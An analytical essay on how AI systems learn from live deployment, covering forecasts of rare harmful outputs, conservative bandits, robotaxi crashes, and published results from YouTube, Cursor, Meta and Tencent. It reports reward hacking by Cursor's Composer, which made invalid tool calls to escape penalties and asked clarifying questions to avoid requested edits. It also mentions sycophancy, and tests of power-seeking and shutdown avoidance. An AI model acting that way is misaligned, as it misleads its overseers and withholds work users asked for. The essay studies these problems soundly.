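A test normally records whether a model misbehaved, but an operator learns more by measuring how close it came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to the query shows a specified behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The method uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment:

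1. Take a sample of queries and measure the elicitation probability, p, of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries with a score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

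Suppose the elicitation probability p is one in a million at the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries and one in 10,000 at the threshold for the riskiest 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 4.1 for the riskiest of 100,000, which means p is about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries could easily produce no bad answers, yet extrapolating from it would still show that deployment would bring queries that produce a bad answer about once in every 60 attempts.

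Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

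They also forecast the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer when each query receives a single reply. This chance could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce one, just as a small p multiplied by a large N can be large.

In a second experiment, with no hostile users, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts from a small sample of these instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points in predicting the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option. The average error was 14 points for questions where the bad option was never the likelier one in the sample. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

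For a system with a billion requests a day, the main limit is how far the results can be extrapolated. The largest deployments in these tests were about a thousand times the size of the sample, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but did not test it, because that would have required millions to billions of queries. An operator could stay within a factor of 1,000 by measuring a million queries, but that takes a lot of computation when each measurement requires hundreds of sampled answers.

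The forecasts also assume that the sample resembles later traffic. Users who adapt their requests to the model's weaknesses violate that assumption. Exploration also violates it, because an untried way of answering can have different elicitation probabilities from the familiar one. The operator would need to measure every new checkpoint and experimental policy separately, and could do so only for behaviours that somebody has thought to specify.

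### Limits on average loss

The conservative linear bandits described earlier belong to a family of methods that build caution into the learning rule itself. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that, at every time t,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the default action would have earned,

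where α is the share that the company is willing to lose.

Under this rule, familiar answers build up a surplus that allows the assistant to try new ones. Suppose programmers accept the familiar answer 60% of the time and α is 10%. The required average is then 0.54, so each familiar answer adds 0.06 to the surplus. An untried answer might never succeed, so the assistant must reserve 0.54 for each trial, which takes nine familiar answers to build up. Once the assistant can be confident that programmers accept the new answer more than 54% of the time, trials no longer reduce the surplus.

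Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first considers the option that ordinary UCB would pick. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the account after that choice and uses the default instead if the estimate is negative. They prove that this safeguard adds a fixed amount to the bound on regret, whereas the simpler approach of building up the account before exploring multiplies the bound. If the operator cares only about average reward, caution therefore reduces it very little in the long run, which supports the case for parallel deployment.

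But like the linear version, this rule does little to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose programmers accept the new answer 70% of the time, but it has the same one-in-ten-million chance of wrecking a project as in the earlier example, which added up to forty wrecked projects a day. If the operator counts a wrecked project as equal to 10,000 rejected suggestions, this risk lowers the average reward by only 0.001, from 0.7 to 0.699, so the new answer passes easily.

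The account permits larger losses at larger scale. In one day, 400 million familiar answers would add 24 million acceptances to it, and the company could lose nearly all of them in a single event without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues also assume that random variation in rewards has thin tails, with extreme outcomes at least as rare as under a bell curve, but heavy-tailed harm violates that assumption.

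Later versions change the rule but still don't limit how bad a single event can be. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards a system actually receives, whereas Wu and colleagues' main guarantees concern expected rewards. The constraint then counts the losses from a disaster, but only after it has happened. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers systems that adapt to each situation. Its constraint still compares overall performance with the baseline's, so gains for some users can offset losses for others.

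An operator who wants to limit severe events has to count them separately. After n harmless trials, the rule of three implies that the next m trials will cause at most 3m/n harms on average. If the operator allows an expected 0.3 harms per stage, each stage can be at most a tenth as large as all the previous trials combined. Growing from one million trials to 400 million would then take 63 stages. The staged release described earlier, by contrast, could grow about thirtyfold in one step because the operator considered only acceptance.

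### Learning without risking the worst event

An operator can restrict exploration to actions that somebody can undo. For example, a coding agent could work on a copy of a project, or draft emails without sending them. This limits how bad each trial can be, so it works even if p is unknown and the losses would otherwise be heavy-tailed. However, the system learns nothing directly about irreversible actions, because it never tries them. Being able to undo an action also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. If an agent posts a password publicly, for instance, deleting the post doesn't help once a stranger has read it.

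It can also be hard to tell which action is safe. A robotaxi's usual fallback is to stop, but most of the mistakes Understanding AI found in its review of 78 Waymo crashes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In another case, a Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot for over eight minutes. But moving can be worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in 2023 with a woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

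Replaying logged cases exposes no users to the new policy. The operator gives the policy situations from old records and counts how often it would choose a dangerous action. If it never does so in three million independent cases, the rule of three puts the rate below one in a million for situations of that type. But when the new policy chooses a different action from the one recorded, the recorded replies and results no longer apply, so the operator can't tell from the log what would have happened next. The log also lacks situations that only the new policy would create.

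Simulation can continue past that point and concentrate on the most dangerous moments. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. A few dozen such cases can be more informative than millions of uneventful miles. But reconstructions of human crashes test only for human mistakes, and software may make mistakes that people rarely make, such as parking on a freeway. The results also depend on how realistically the simulated road users react. Kalra and Paddock recommend developing methods beyond road testing but warn that uncertainty will remain.

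Near misses come from real use and are more common than the harm itself. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo said in its recall filing that no collisions had occurred, and it released a software fix in November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo released the fix. The near misses revealed the flaw, and perhaps a failed repair, before any car had hit a child.

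Near misses are less useful for calculating how likely a collision is. Suppose 183,000 trials produce 18 near misses and no harm. The rate of near misses is 18/183,000, and by the rule of three, at most 3/18 of them lead to harm. Multiplying the two gives 3/183,000, the same bound the operator had without counting near misses. To get a tighter bound, the operator needs evidence from another source about how often near misses lead to harm.

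Borrowing that ratio from another system is risky. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were about three. Part of the gap may come from differences in how people and robotaxi companies report injuries. The borrowed ratio overstated the danger here, but one could just as easily understate the danger of a system that fails in unfamiliar ways.

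## Comparing the calculation with systems that learn from live users

Several companies have published results from systems that learn from their users. If the calculation is right, exploring on a small share of traffic should do little harm overall and find better options that take only one step, while slow updates should do harm however many users there are. An improvement alone doesn't confirm the argument, because a system can also improve without exploring, by learning from feedback on its usual behaviour.

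### Reserved slots for new videos

The clearest experiments on deliberate exploration come from video recommendation. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's work on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users. The platform's recommender favoured videos that had already done well, so many uploads never reached enough viewers to show whether people liked them.

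An ordinary A/B test misses most of the benefit of exploring, because both groups of users choose from the same library. Suppose exploration lowers viewing by 0.1% among the users who do it, but finds new hits that raise everyone's viewing by 0.5%. Viewing then rises 0.4% in the exploring group and 0.5% in the control group, so the test shows a loss of 0.1%. A small test also gives each new video too few trials. If 5% of users explore the whole library, each new video gets a twentieth of the trials it would get after a full launch.

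Su and colleagues solved both problems by splitting the videos along with the users. Each group saw only its own share of the videos, in proportion to the group's size, so that 5% of users would explore 5% of the videos. The control group kept the existing recommender, and the other group had the same recommender with some slots reserved for videos that were new or had few positive responses. A video lost access to these slots once enough viewers had responded well to it, and Su and colleagues counted only the responses it received after that.

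They also tested a gentler method, a form of Thompson sampling. The recommender normally ranks videos by the predicted chance that a viewer will finish them. This method replaced each prediction with a random draw that varied more for videos the system knew less about. The table shows how much each method increased the number of videos that passed various thresholds.

| Positive responses after exploration | Reserved slots | Randomised ranking |
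|---|---|---|
| Over 100 in 7 days | +119.4% | +5.3% |
| Over 1,000 in 7 days | +58.5% | +5.7% |
| Over 10,000 in 3 months | +48.2% | – |
| Over 1 million in 3 months | +51.0% | – |
| Over 10 million in 3 months | +53.8% | – |

The reserved slots increased the number of major hits by about as much as the number of moderate successes, so the system wasn't just promoting mediocre videos. Creators also responded by making more videos that found an audience, an effect the calculation leaves out.

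Randomised ranking found far fewer successful videos. One likely reason is that it could only reorder the few hundred candidates selected by an earlier stage. A video that didn't reach the ranking stage was an excluded action, however many people used the platform. The reserved slots had their own selection process for new and little-known videos.

The gentler method did not visibly harm viewers' experience, however. Su and colleagues compared it with the existing recommender in an ordinary A/B test for six weeks, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Viewers responded well to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users, as estimated by a model that predicts survey answers, also rose. Su and colleagues suggest that viewers discovered new interests and that those on this platform prefer fresh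 videos.

The evidence that the reserved slots benefited viewers is less direct. In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the library from some users. The number of satisfied users fell roughly in proportion to the number of successful videos lost, and the drop grew over time. They infer that adding successful videos would help, though they expect the benefit to level off. Hiding videos that people already enjoy may also hurt viewers more than adding new ones helps them. The study does not report how much the reserved slots reduced engagement.

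Another experiment, by Su and colleagues, separates the effect of exploration from that of ordinary feedback. They collected one set of records from a recommender that explored by Thompson sampling and another from one that didn't. They trained a model on each set and used both models in the same non-exploring recommender. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory data, and its advantage grew over three months. Both models had learned from user feedback, so the advantage came from the deliberate variation in what users had seen. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, although it concerns choosing among existing videos rather than inventing new behaviour.

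### What exploration cost on YouTube

*Online Matching* reports the loss from exploration in its 2023 YouTube experiments. The system showed each explored video at a fixed position on the page, so the usual ranking couldn't affect how people responded to it. The first two experiments looked for good new videos to recommend to everyone else. The third tried to show users more of the library, using a tenth of a larger collection of new videos. The last column multiplies the loss among exploring users by their share of traffic.

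| Videos explored | Share of traffic | Loss of engagement in that traffic | Loss averaged over all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | 1% | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| Three times as many | 2% | 0.19% | 0.0038% |
| Slightly fewer than in the second row | 6% | 0.05% | 0.0030% |

The second and third experiments explored similar numbers of videos, and their total losses were about the same even though the third used three times as much traffic. This fits the earlier result that the total loss from learning about a set of options depends little on how many people share it. When new options keep arriving, more exploration traffic can even improve results for each exploring user, because the system identifies bad videos sooner and stops showing them. However, three experiments with different aims are too few to establish a rule.

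Satisfied engagement in the other 98% to 99% of traffic rose by 0.08% in the first experiment and 0.15% in the second. Averaged over all traffic, these gains were forty to fifty times the losses. Engagement with new videos rose by 5.3% and 8.3%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.04% over several weeks.

Exploration doesn't account for all of these gains, because the control group had none of the system, including its method of matching videos to users. A simpler version explored the same 1% of traffic but ignored how closely each user resembled each cluster of viewers, and it gained only 0.03%. More than half of the 0.08% gain therefore came from a better model of the users.

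YouTube's traffic also failed to make up for delay. A viewer's response typically took 45 minutes to affect later recommendations. In that time, the system's optimistic rule could keep showing the same promising video to too many people, so the designers had the system choose at random among the top five. When they added 20 minutes to the delay, the total reward from explored videos fell by 12%, and when they added 40 minutes, it fell by 23%.

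### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab writes its own suggestions, whereas video recommenders choose from a library. Its random variation comes from the language model, and training favours the responses that earn the most reward. Tab handles 400 million requests a day and has a new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours, which makes it one of the closest real systems to the one the argument describes.

Under the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give (0.75 for acceptance, −0.25 for rejection), a suggestion that a programmer would accept with probability p earns on average

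0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether Tab can suggest more edits elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Suppose programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject about 49, instead of 70. The total under the simplified reward would rise from 5 to about 10.6, mostly because unwanted suggestions would interrupt programmers less often.

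A system can learn when to stay silent without much exploration, because it finds out whether the programmer wanted each suggestion it displays, and the reward for silence is fixed at zero. Jackson and colleagues mention a simpler approach that GitHub Copilot used in 2022, in which a separate filter hid suggestions that scored below 15%. They preferred to train the model itself, but they don't report how a filter trained on the same feedback would have performed.

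Learning when to make a suggestion is harder. If Tab wrongly predicts that programmers will reject a certain kind of suggestion, it rarely makes one and can get stuck as a greedy policy does. The model's randomness may still produce such a suggestion occasionally, but Jackson and colleagues give no exploration rate, so readers can't calculate from the post how long the correction would take. Tab's results show that heavy traffic can help remove unwanted behaviour quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it can help a system discover new behaviour.

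### Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out longer tasks, such as editing several files and running commands. A second post by Jackson and colleagues describes how Cursor trains it on users' responses and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each candidate first has to pass a set of tests, since an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the results were:

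| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Measuring such changes doesn't take much traffic. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before, a relative increase of 2.28% is about 1.8 percentage points, and the formula for rare deviations gives a sample of fewer than 4,000 edits by the new version, alongside a large comparison group. Training the model takes far more. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens per cycle and report that the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress. Training needs more data because it has to adjust all of the model's weights, often from a single reaction to a long series of actions, while an A/B test estimates only one difference. The earlier sample sizes therefore understate the traffic this kind of learning requires.

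Composer also learns much of its skill offline. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the next version began as an existing open model, was trained further on code, and then practised on simulated programming tasks. In simulation, the model can attempt the same problem several times from the same starting point, whereas a live user normally sees only one attempt. During this training, the model discovered solutions without users, and both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose. In earlier experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning improved accuracy but reduced the range of problems a model could solve.

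Composer did discover new behaviour during live training, but in two cases Cursor didn't want it. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. In one case, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Suppose success scored 1, failure scored −1 and a task had a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt would score −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would remove the example and avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

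In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit them, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward. A reward of zero for doing nothing works well for Tab, because making no suggestion is often the right choice, but it encourages an agent to avoid work the user has asked for.

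Both exploits need only one unusual action, a broken call or a question, so according to the calculation, live traffic can find strategies like these. Heavy traffic helps training find such an action whether it serves users or only raises the measured reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because users who want to get work done will object. But that protection depends on users noticing and disliking the behaviour, and people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

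### Feedback without deliberate exploration

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on an even more selective signal, the "Love" reaction, which Meta AI users can add by holding a finger on a response. Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive this reaction, using a million examples from responses the deployed chatbot had already given. Building the reward model therefore required no special experiment on users.

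These reactions don't represent all use of the chatbot, because they clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the AI. People often used them to end a conversation on a warm note, so a chatbot could raise its predicted score by saying goodbye more warmly, without giving better answers. Meta combined this reward with one for helpfulness, based on expert comparisons, and one that penalised harmful responses.

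Users can also show a system what it should have done. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion tool at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that programmers eventually wrote. Once a programmer had finished editing a gap in the code, the tool treated whatever filled it as the right answer. Another language model shortened this code to the length of a single suggestion and checked its quality. The tool then learned to produce the shortened version directly.

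The acceptance rate for Tencent's tool rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. More than 10,000 people used the tool each day, making an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total. But the main training set contained only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. Acceptance rose by 39% in relative terms, compared with 28% for Tab, which has about 150 times as much traffic. Tencent's result shows that a company can obtain a large improvement without enormous traffic or deliberate exploration. It doesn't show that Tencent's method is better, because the two products started from different models and their acceptance rates measure different things.

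Corrections help with excluded actions because they contain answers the model didn't give. If Tencent's tool never suggested a certain function, but programmers kept typing it themselves, the training data would include it. With exploration alone, the tool would have to suggest the function by chance before anyone could accept it. Corrections are still limited by what users know how to do and what they consider good enough. Dong, Liang and colleagues warn that programmers sometimes leave quick, untidy fixes in their code.

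The monthly figures compare different periods, so changes in users or their projects may explain part of the rise. Over those months, the team mainly improved how it extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the examples. In a separate offline test on Python code, increasing the data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples also improved the model's predictions, with no clear sign of levelling off. Among users outside Tencent, acceptance was 37.6% for the new model and 25.0% for the old one, so the improvement wasn't limited to Tencent's own programmers.

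Training on old records can improve a shopping assistant as well. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a model learned from about 6,300 conversations on the Chinese site JD.com that had ended in a purchase, and from remarks in which customers corrected or rejected recommendations. In conversations held out for testing, it then ranked the purchased product first 42% of the time, up from 27%. Another language model judged that 60% of its responses resolved the customer's complaint, up from about 55%.

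Zhang and colleagues didn't test the new model on live customers. Their ranking measure treats the product a customer bought as the only right answer. A product that the customer would have preferred but never saw counts as a mistake, so the records can't show whether the new model would find better products than the old system.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares corrections with simple verdicts. A language model attempted each of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank four times. Its weights never changed, but after each conversation it wrote a short lesson to an external memory that it could consult later. In one version it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

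| Feedback | Average success rate | Tasks solved that the model never solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | – |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | 5 of 84 |
| Success or failure, plus corrections | 17.0% | 22 of 84 |

With only a verdict, the model had to find the right actions itself, and it rarely did on tasks beyond its initial ability. Corrections supplied the actions it hadn't tried. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. When the weaker model read the lessons Sonnet 5 had collected, its success rate rose to 28.9%, so an operator could share written lessons between instances without releasing a new checkpoint.

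These conditions were favourable. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, the simulated feedback was always correct, and the same tasks recurred. Real corrections often arrive late or contain errors, and real customers may never repeat a request in the same form.

Repeated rounds of training can improve a model after collecting more experience within one round stops helping. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models played two text-based puzzle games without knowing the rules, wrote lessons from their games and used them in later ones. More lessons helped at first, but the gains stopped as the lessons filled the space available for the model's input. Training the lessons into the model's weights and then collecting new games with the improved model raised performance again. Each training cycle used between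 1,280 and 6,400 games. The experiment supports the value of repeated rounds, but it provides little evidence about learning from people because the feedback came from games that always reported the result correctly.

### When learning decays

Most published studies follow one or a few rounds of improvement, so they may end before problems appear. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes 127 simulated "lives" of small language models that worked during the day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most of these models had 600 million parameters and bought products in a simulated online shop, where they started with a score of about 13 out of 100.

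When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two. The score still fell when the model could also read the user's comments. In a year-long version of that experiment, the average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5. Changing how the model stored what it learned didn't prevent the decline either.

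Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge users' reactions. One version counted polite remarks as approval, such as thanks from a customer who was giving up without buying anything. Three of its five lives collapsed after the first night of training, when they had learned from one to three such failures. An improved version ignored reactions that weren't a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the judge that had access to the truth, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day, compared with twenty. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

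Parallel deployment could help with some of these problems. In a single life, one mistaken lesson could make up most of the first night's training, but pooling lessons from a thousand users would dilute it. Pooling would also raise the number of clear lessons from two a day to 2,000. It is unknown whether this would have prevented the slow decline, because each model in the study learned only from its own work.

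Pooling wouldn't help when users share the same mistaken impression. In another experiment, models handled customer-service requests, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had made the right change in the company's database. They often thanked it sincerely after a failure. Only 20% of the conversations that the judge accepted had succeeded. A model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. It had learned from about 2.6 conversations a day, so a thousand such models would learn from about 2,600 a day, and about 2,100 of those would train them to repeat a failure.

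Even correct lessons made the larger model worse at some tasks. When the judge was given the true outcome, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline requests, because the models succeeded at those most often. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. The tests were small and there were only three lives per condition, so the retail decline could be chance. The drop in telephone support resembles the loss of variety in other experiments where models trained mainly on their successes.

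These models were far smaller than those in commercial products, and the users were simulated. In the shop, the models learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of giving up, so the results might differ for more complex skills. A short A/B test would still miss the risk the study describes, since several of these systems looked successful for a week or two before they declined.

### What companies choose to publish

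Companies have more reason to announce a learning system that works than one they abandoned. Cursor's post about Tab introduced a model that had become the default, and the YouTube and Tencent papers also describe systems that produced gains. Su and colleagues write that ordinary tests of exploration often show neutral or negative results. A company that relied on such a test might drop exploration that would have helped in the long term and publish nothing, so unpublished results could include useful methods as well as failed ones.

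Heavy traffic protects against mistaking noise for a gain, but it doesn't remove this selection. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a model with a method that does nothing on average, and the versions' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. The best version will typically be about 1.9% better than the old model, and a large A/B test will confirm it. The improvement is real for that version, but a reader who sees only the published result would wrongly credit the method. The company could not expect another 1.9% from its next update.

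A record of every attempt would let readers tell the difference. Kongsilp reports collapsed lives along with successful ones, which made the decline visible. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before release, but doesn't report in its post how many fail or how many released versions are worse than the ones they replace.

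## Turning the result into a forecast of learning from deployment

The published results cover weeks or months of learning. Some forecasters extend the same idea over years and expect AI systems to master whole jobs by pooling what their copies learn at work. This forecast depends on how much each extra instance adds once there are many, and on how many serial rounds fit in the forecast period.

### Forecasts that rest on pooled experience

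Most deployed language models don't learn directly from their users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026) explains that companies normally freeze a model's weights on release, partly because teaching a model something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. A model that seems to remember a customer is usually reading stored notes. *Continual learning* would let the weights keep improving as the model works. Cursor already does something similar by retraining its models on users' responses every few hours, but only in a field where feedback arrives quickly.

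The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much more from continual learning. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted what might look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AIs do different jobs throughout the economy and learn while doing them. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Patel's view that this could happen without further algorithmic progress, because the AI would combine the experience of all its copies. Mowshowitz replies that models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually, since people would build around what the models can already do.

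Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how the pooling might work. Specialised agents would go out and do jobs, then bring their lessons back to a central model that merges them in batches. Patel thought continual learning at a human level might take another five to ten years, and expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 consulting agents would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Patel's guess was a power law in the number of instances:

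Error with N instances = error with one instance × N^(−a).

The forecast depends heavily on the exponent a.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in error from ten times as many instances | 21% | 68% |
| Instances needed to halve the error | 1,024 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Error with a million instances, relative to one | 25% | 0.1% |

Averaging independent observations of the same thing reduces error with an exponent of 0.5, and regret per agent falls at the same rate in the theorems on parallel learning. With an exponent of 0.1, a thousand instances halve the error and a million cut it to a quarter.

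On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel predicted instead that the returns to being ahead will grow, because the best model will attract the most useful work and learn the most from it. Companies would then want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. Under continual learning, the company would have given up four months of experience by waiting.

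These predictions are hard to reconcile with diminishing returns. Patel had also observed in December that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition between AI companies. Both predictions can be right if customers are very sensitive to quality. Suppose the leader has twice as much data as its rival. With an exponent of 0.1, the leader makes 7% fewer errors and keeps its lead only if that difference attracts twice as much use. With an exponent of 0.5, it makes 29% fewer errors, which could plausibly attract that much. In general, if use is proportional to error^(−b), where b is customers' sensitivity to quality, the lead grows only when b times the exponent, a, is greater than 1. That requires b to exceed 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

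A company can also keep its customers without pooling what its AI learns from them. Patel points out that a business whose AI has spent months learning how the business works would have to train a replacement from scratch. That protects the seller, but it doesn't make the model better for anyone else. Patel also says that merging many customers' separately trained weights into one model may be harder than updating each customer's copy.

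### What the billionth copy can still learn

One reply to Patel is that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, so even the billionth copy of an AI researcher might see something important that the others missed. This is compatible with diminishing returns, and a simple model shows why. Suppose the k-th most common situation in a job occurs with probability proportional to k^(−s), where s is greater than 1. After N tasks, the chance that the next task is one no instance has met before falls roughly as

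N^(−(1 − 1/s)).

If s is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and after a billion tasks the next one has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being new, leaving out constant factors. If s is 1.11, the tail is much longer, the exponent is 0.1, and the next task still has about a 1 in 8 chance of being new.

The reply is therefore right that later copies keep finding new things when the tail is long. But a long tail also means the share of unfamiliar tasks shrinks slowly, so each further improvement takes far more instances. The system also has to learn from a situation it may have met only once. That is possible if the failure is obvious or the user supplies a correction, but not if it takes 183,000 trials to tell a slightly better answer from a worse one.

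Many copies can also make up for slow learning. A reply under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that a group of AIs might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, yet still learn it faster because tens of thousands of copies collect data at once. With 20,000 copies, a skill that takes a person a year would take about 18 days. The reply makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars.

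### Whether contact with the world takes serial time

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) agrees with Patel that AI systems will have to learn most jobs by doing them, and argues that this will be slow. Reed disputes the idea that AI researchers working inside a data centre could quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

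Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Learning more efficiently from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. In simulated practice, an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a skill without real results to check against. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Some data also don't exist until real customers, voters or opponents react to something. Reed concludes that the only source of problems to learn from is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time".

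Reed treats coding as an exception because the text a programmer produces is the work itself. Cursor's Composer fits this view, since it learned much of its skill from simulated programming tasks.

Reed's reasons support the need for deployment better than the claim that it has to be slow. A million copies could serve a million shops at once and learn a good deal about customers in one day. Time becomes the constraint when results take months to appear, when an event is rare, such as a presidential election, or when the next experiment depends on the outcome of the last. Reed adds that jobs may change as AI takes them over, and if they do, old data lose their value and the learning has to continue. Companies might avoid some deployment by building their own factories and recording the workers, but as Reed says, this would also take time and a lot of money.

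### Daily updates in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes continual updating that hardly relies on customers. In the scenario's January 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that never really finishes training. OpenBrain updates the weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. The model also practises on video games, coding problems and research tasks, and learns from recordings of people OpenBrain pays to do long tasks. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, so its 365 rounds of updates a year involve no public use.

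The group has revised its forecasts several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

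The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

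This acceleration comes from AI doing AI research, which gets its feedback largely from experiments on computers. Doubts about learning from customers are therefore a weak objection to the group's forecast. The forecast is also weak evidence for Patel's argument, because a model could become an excellent researcher without pooling any experience from shops or hospitals.

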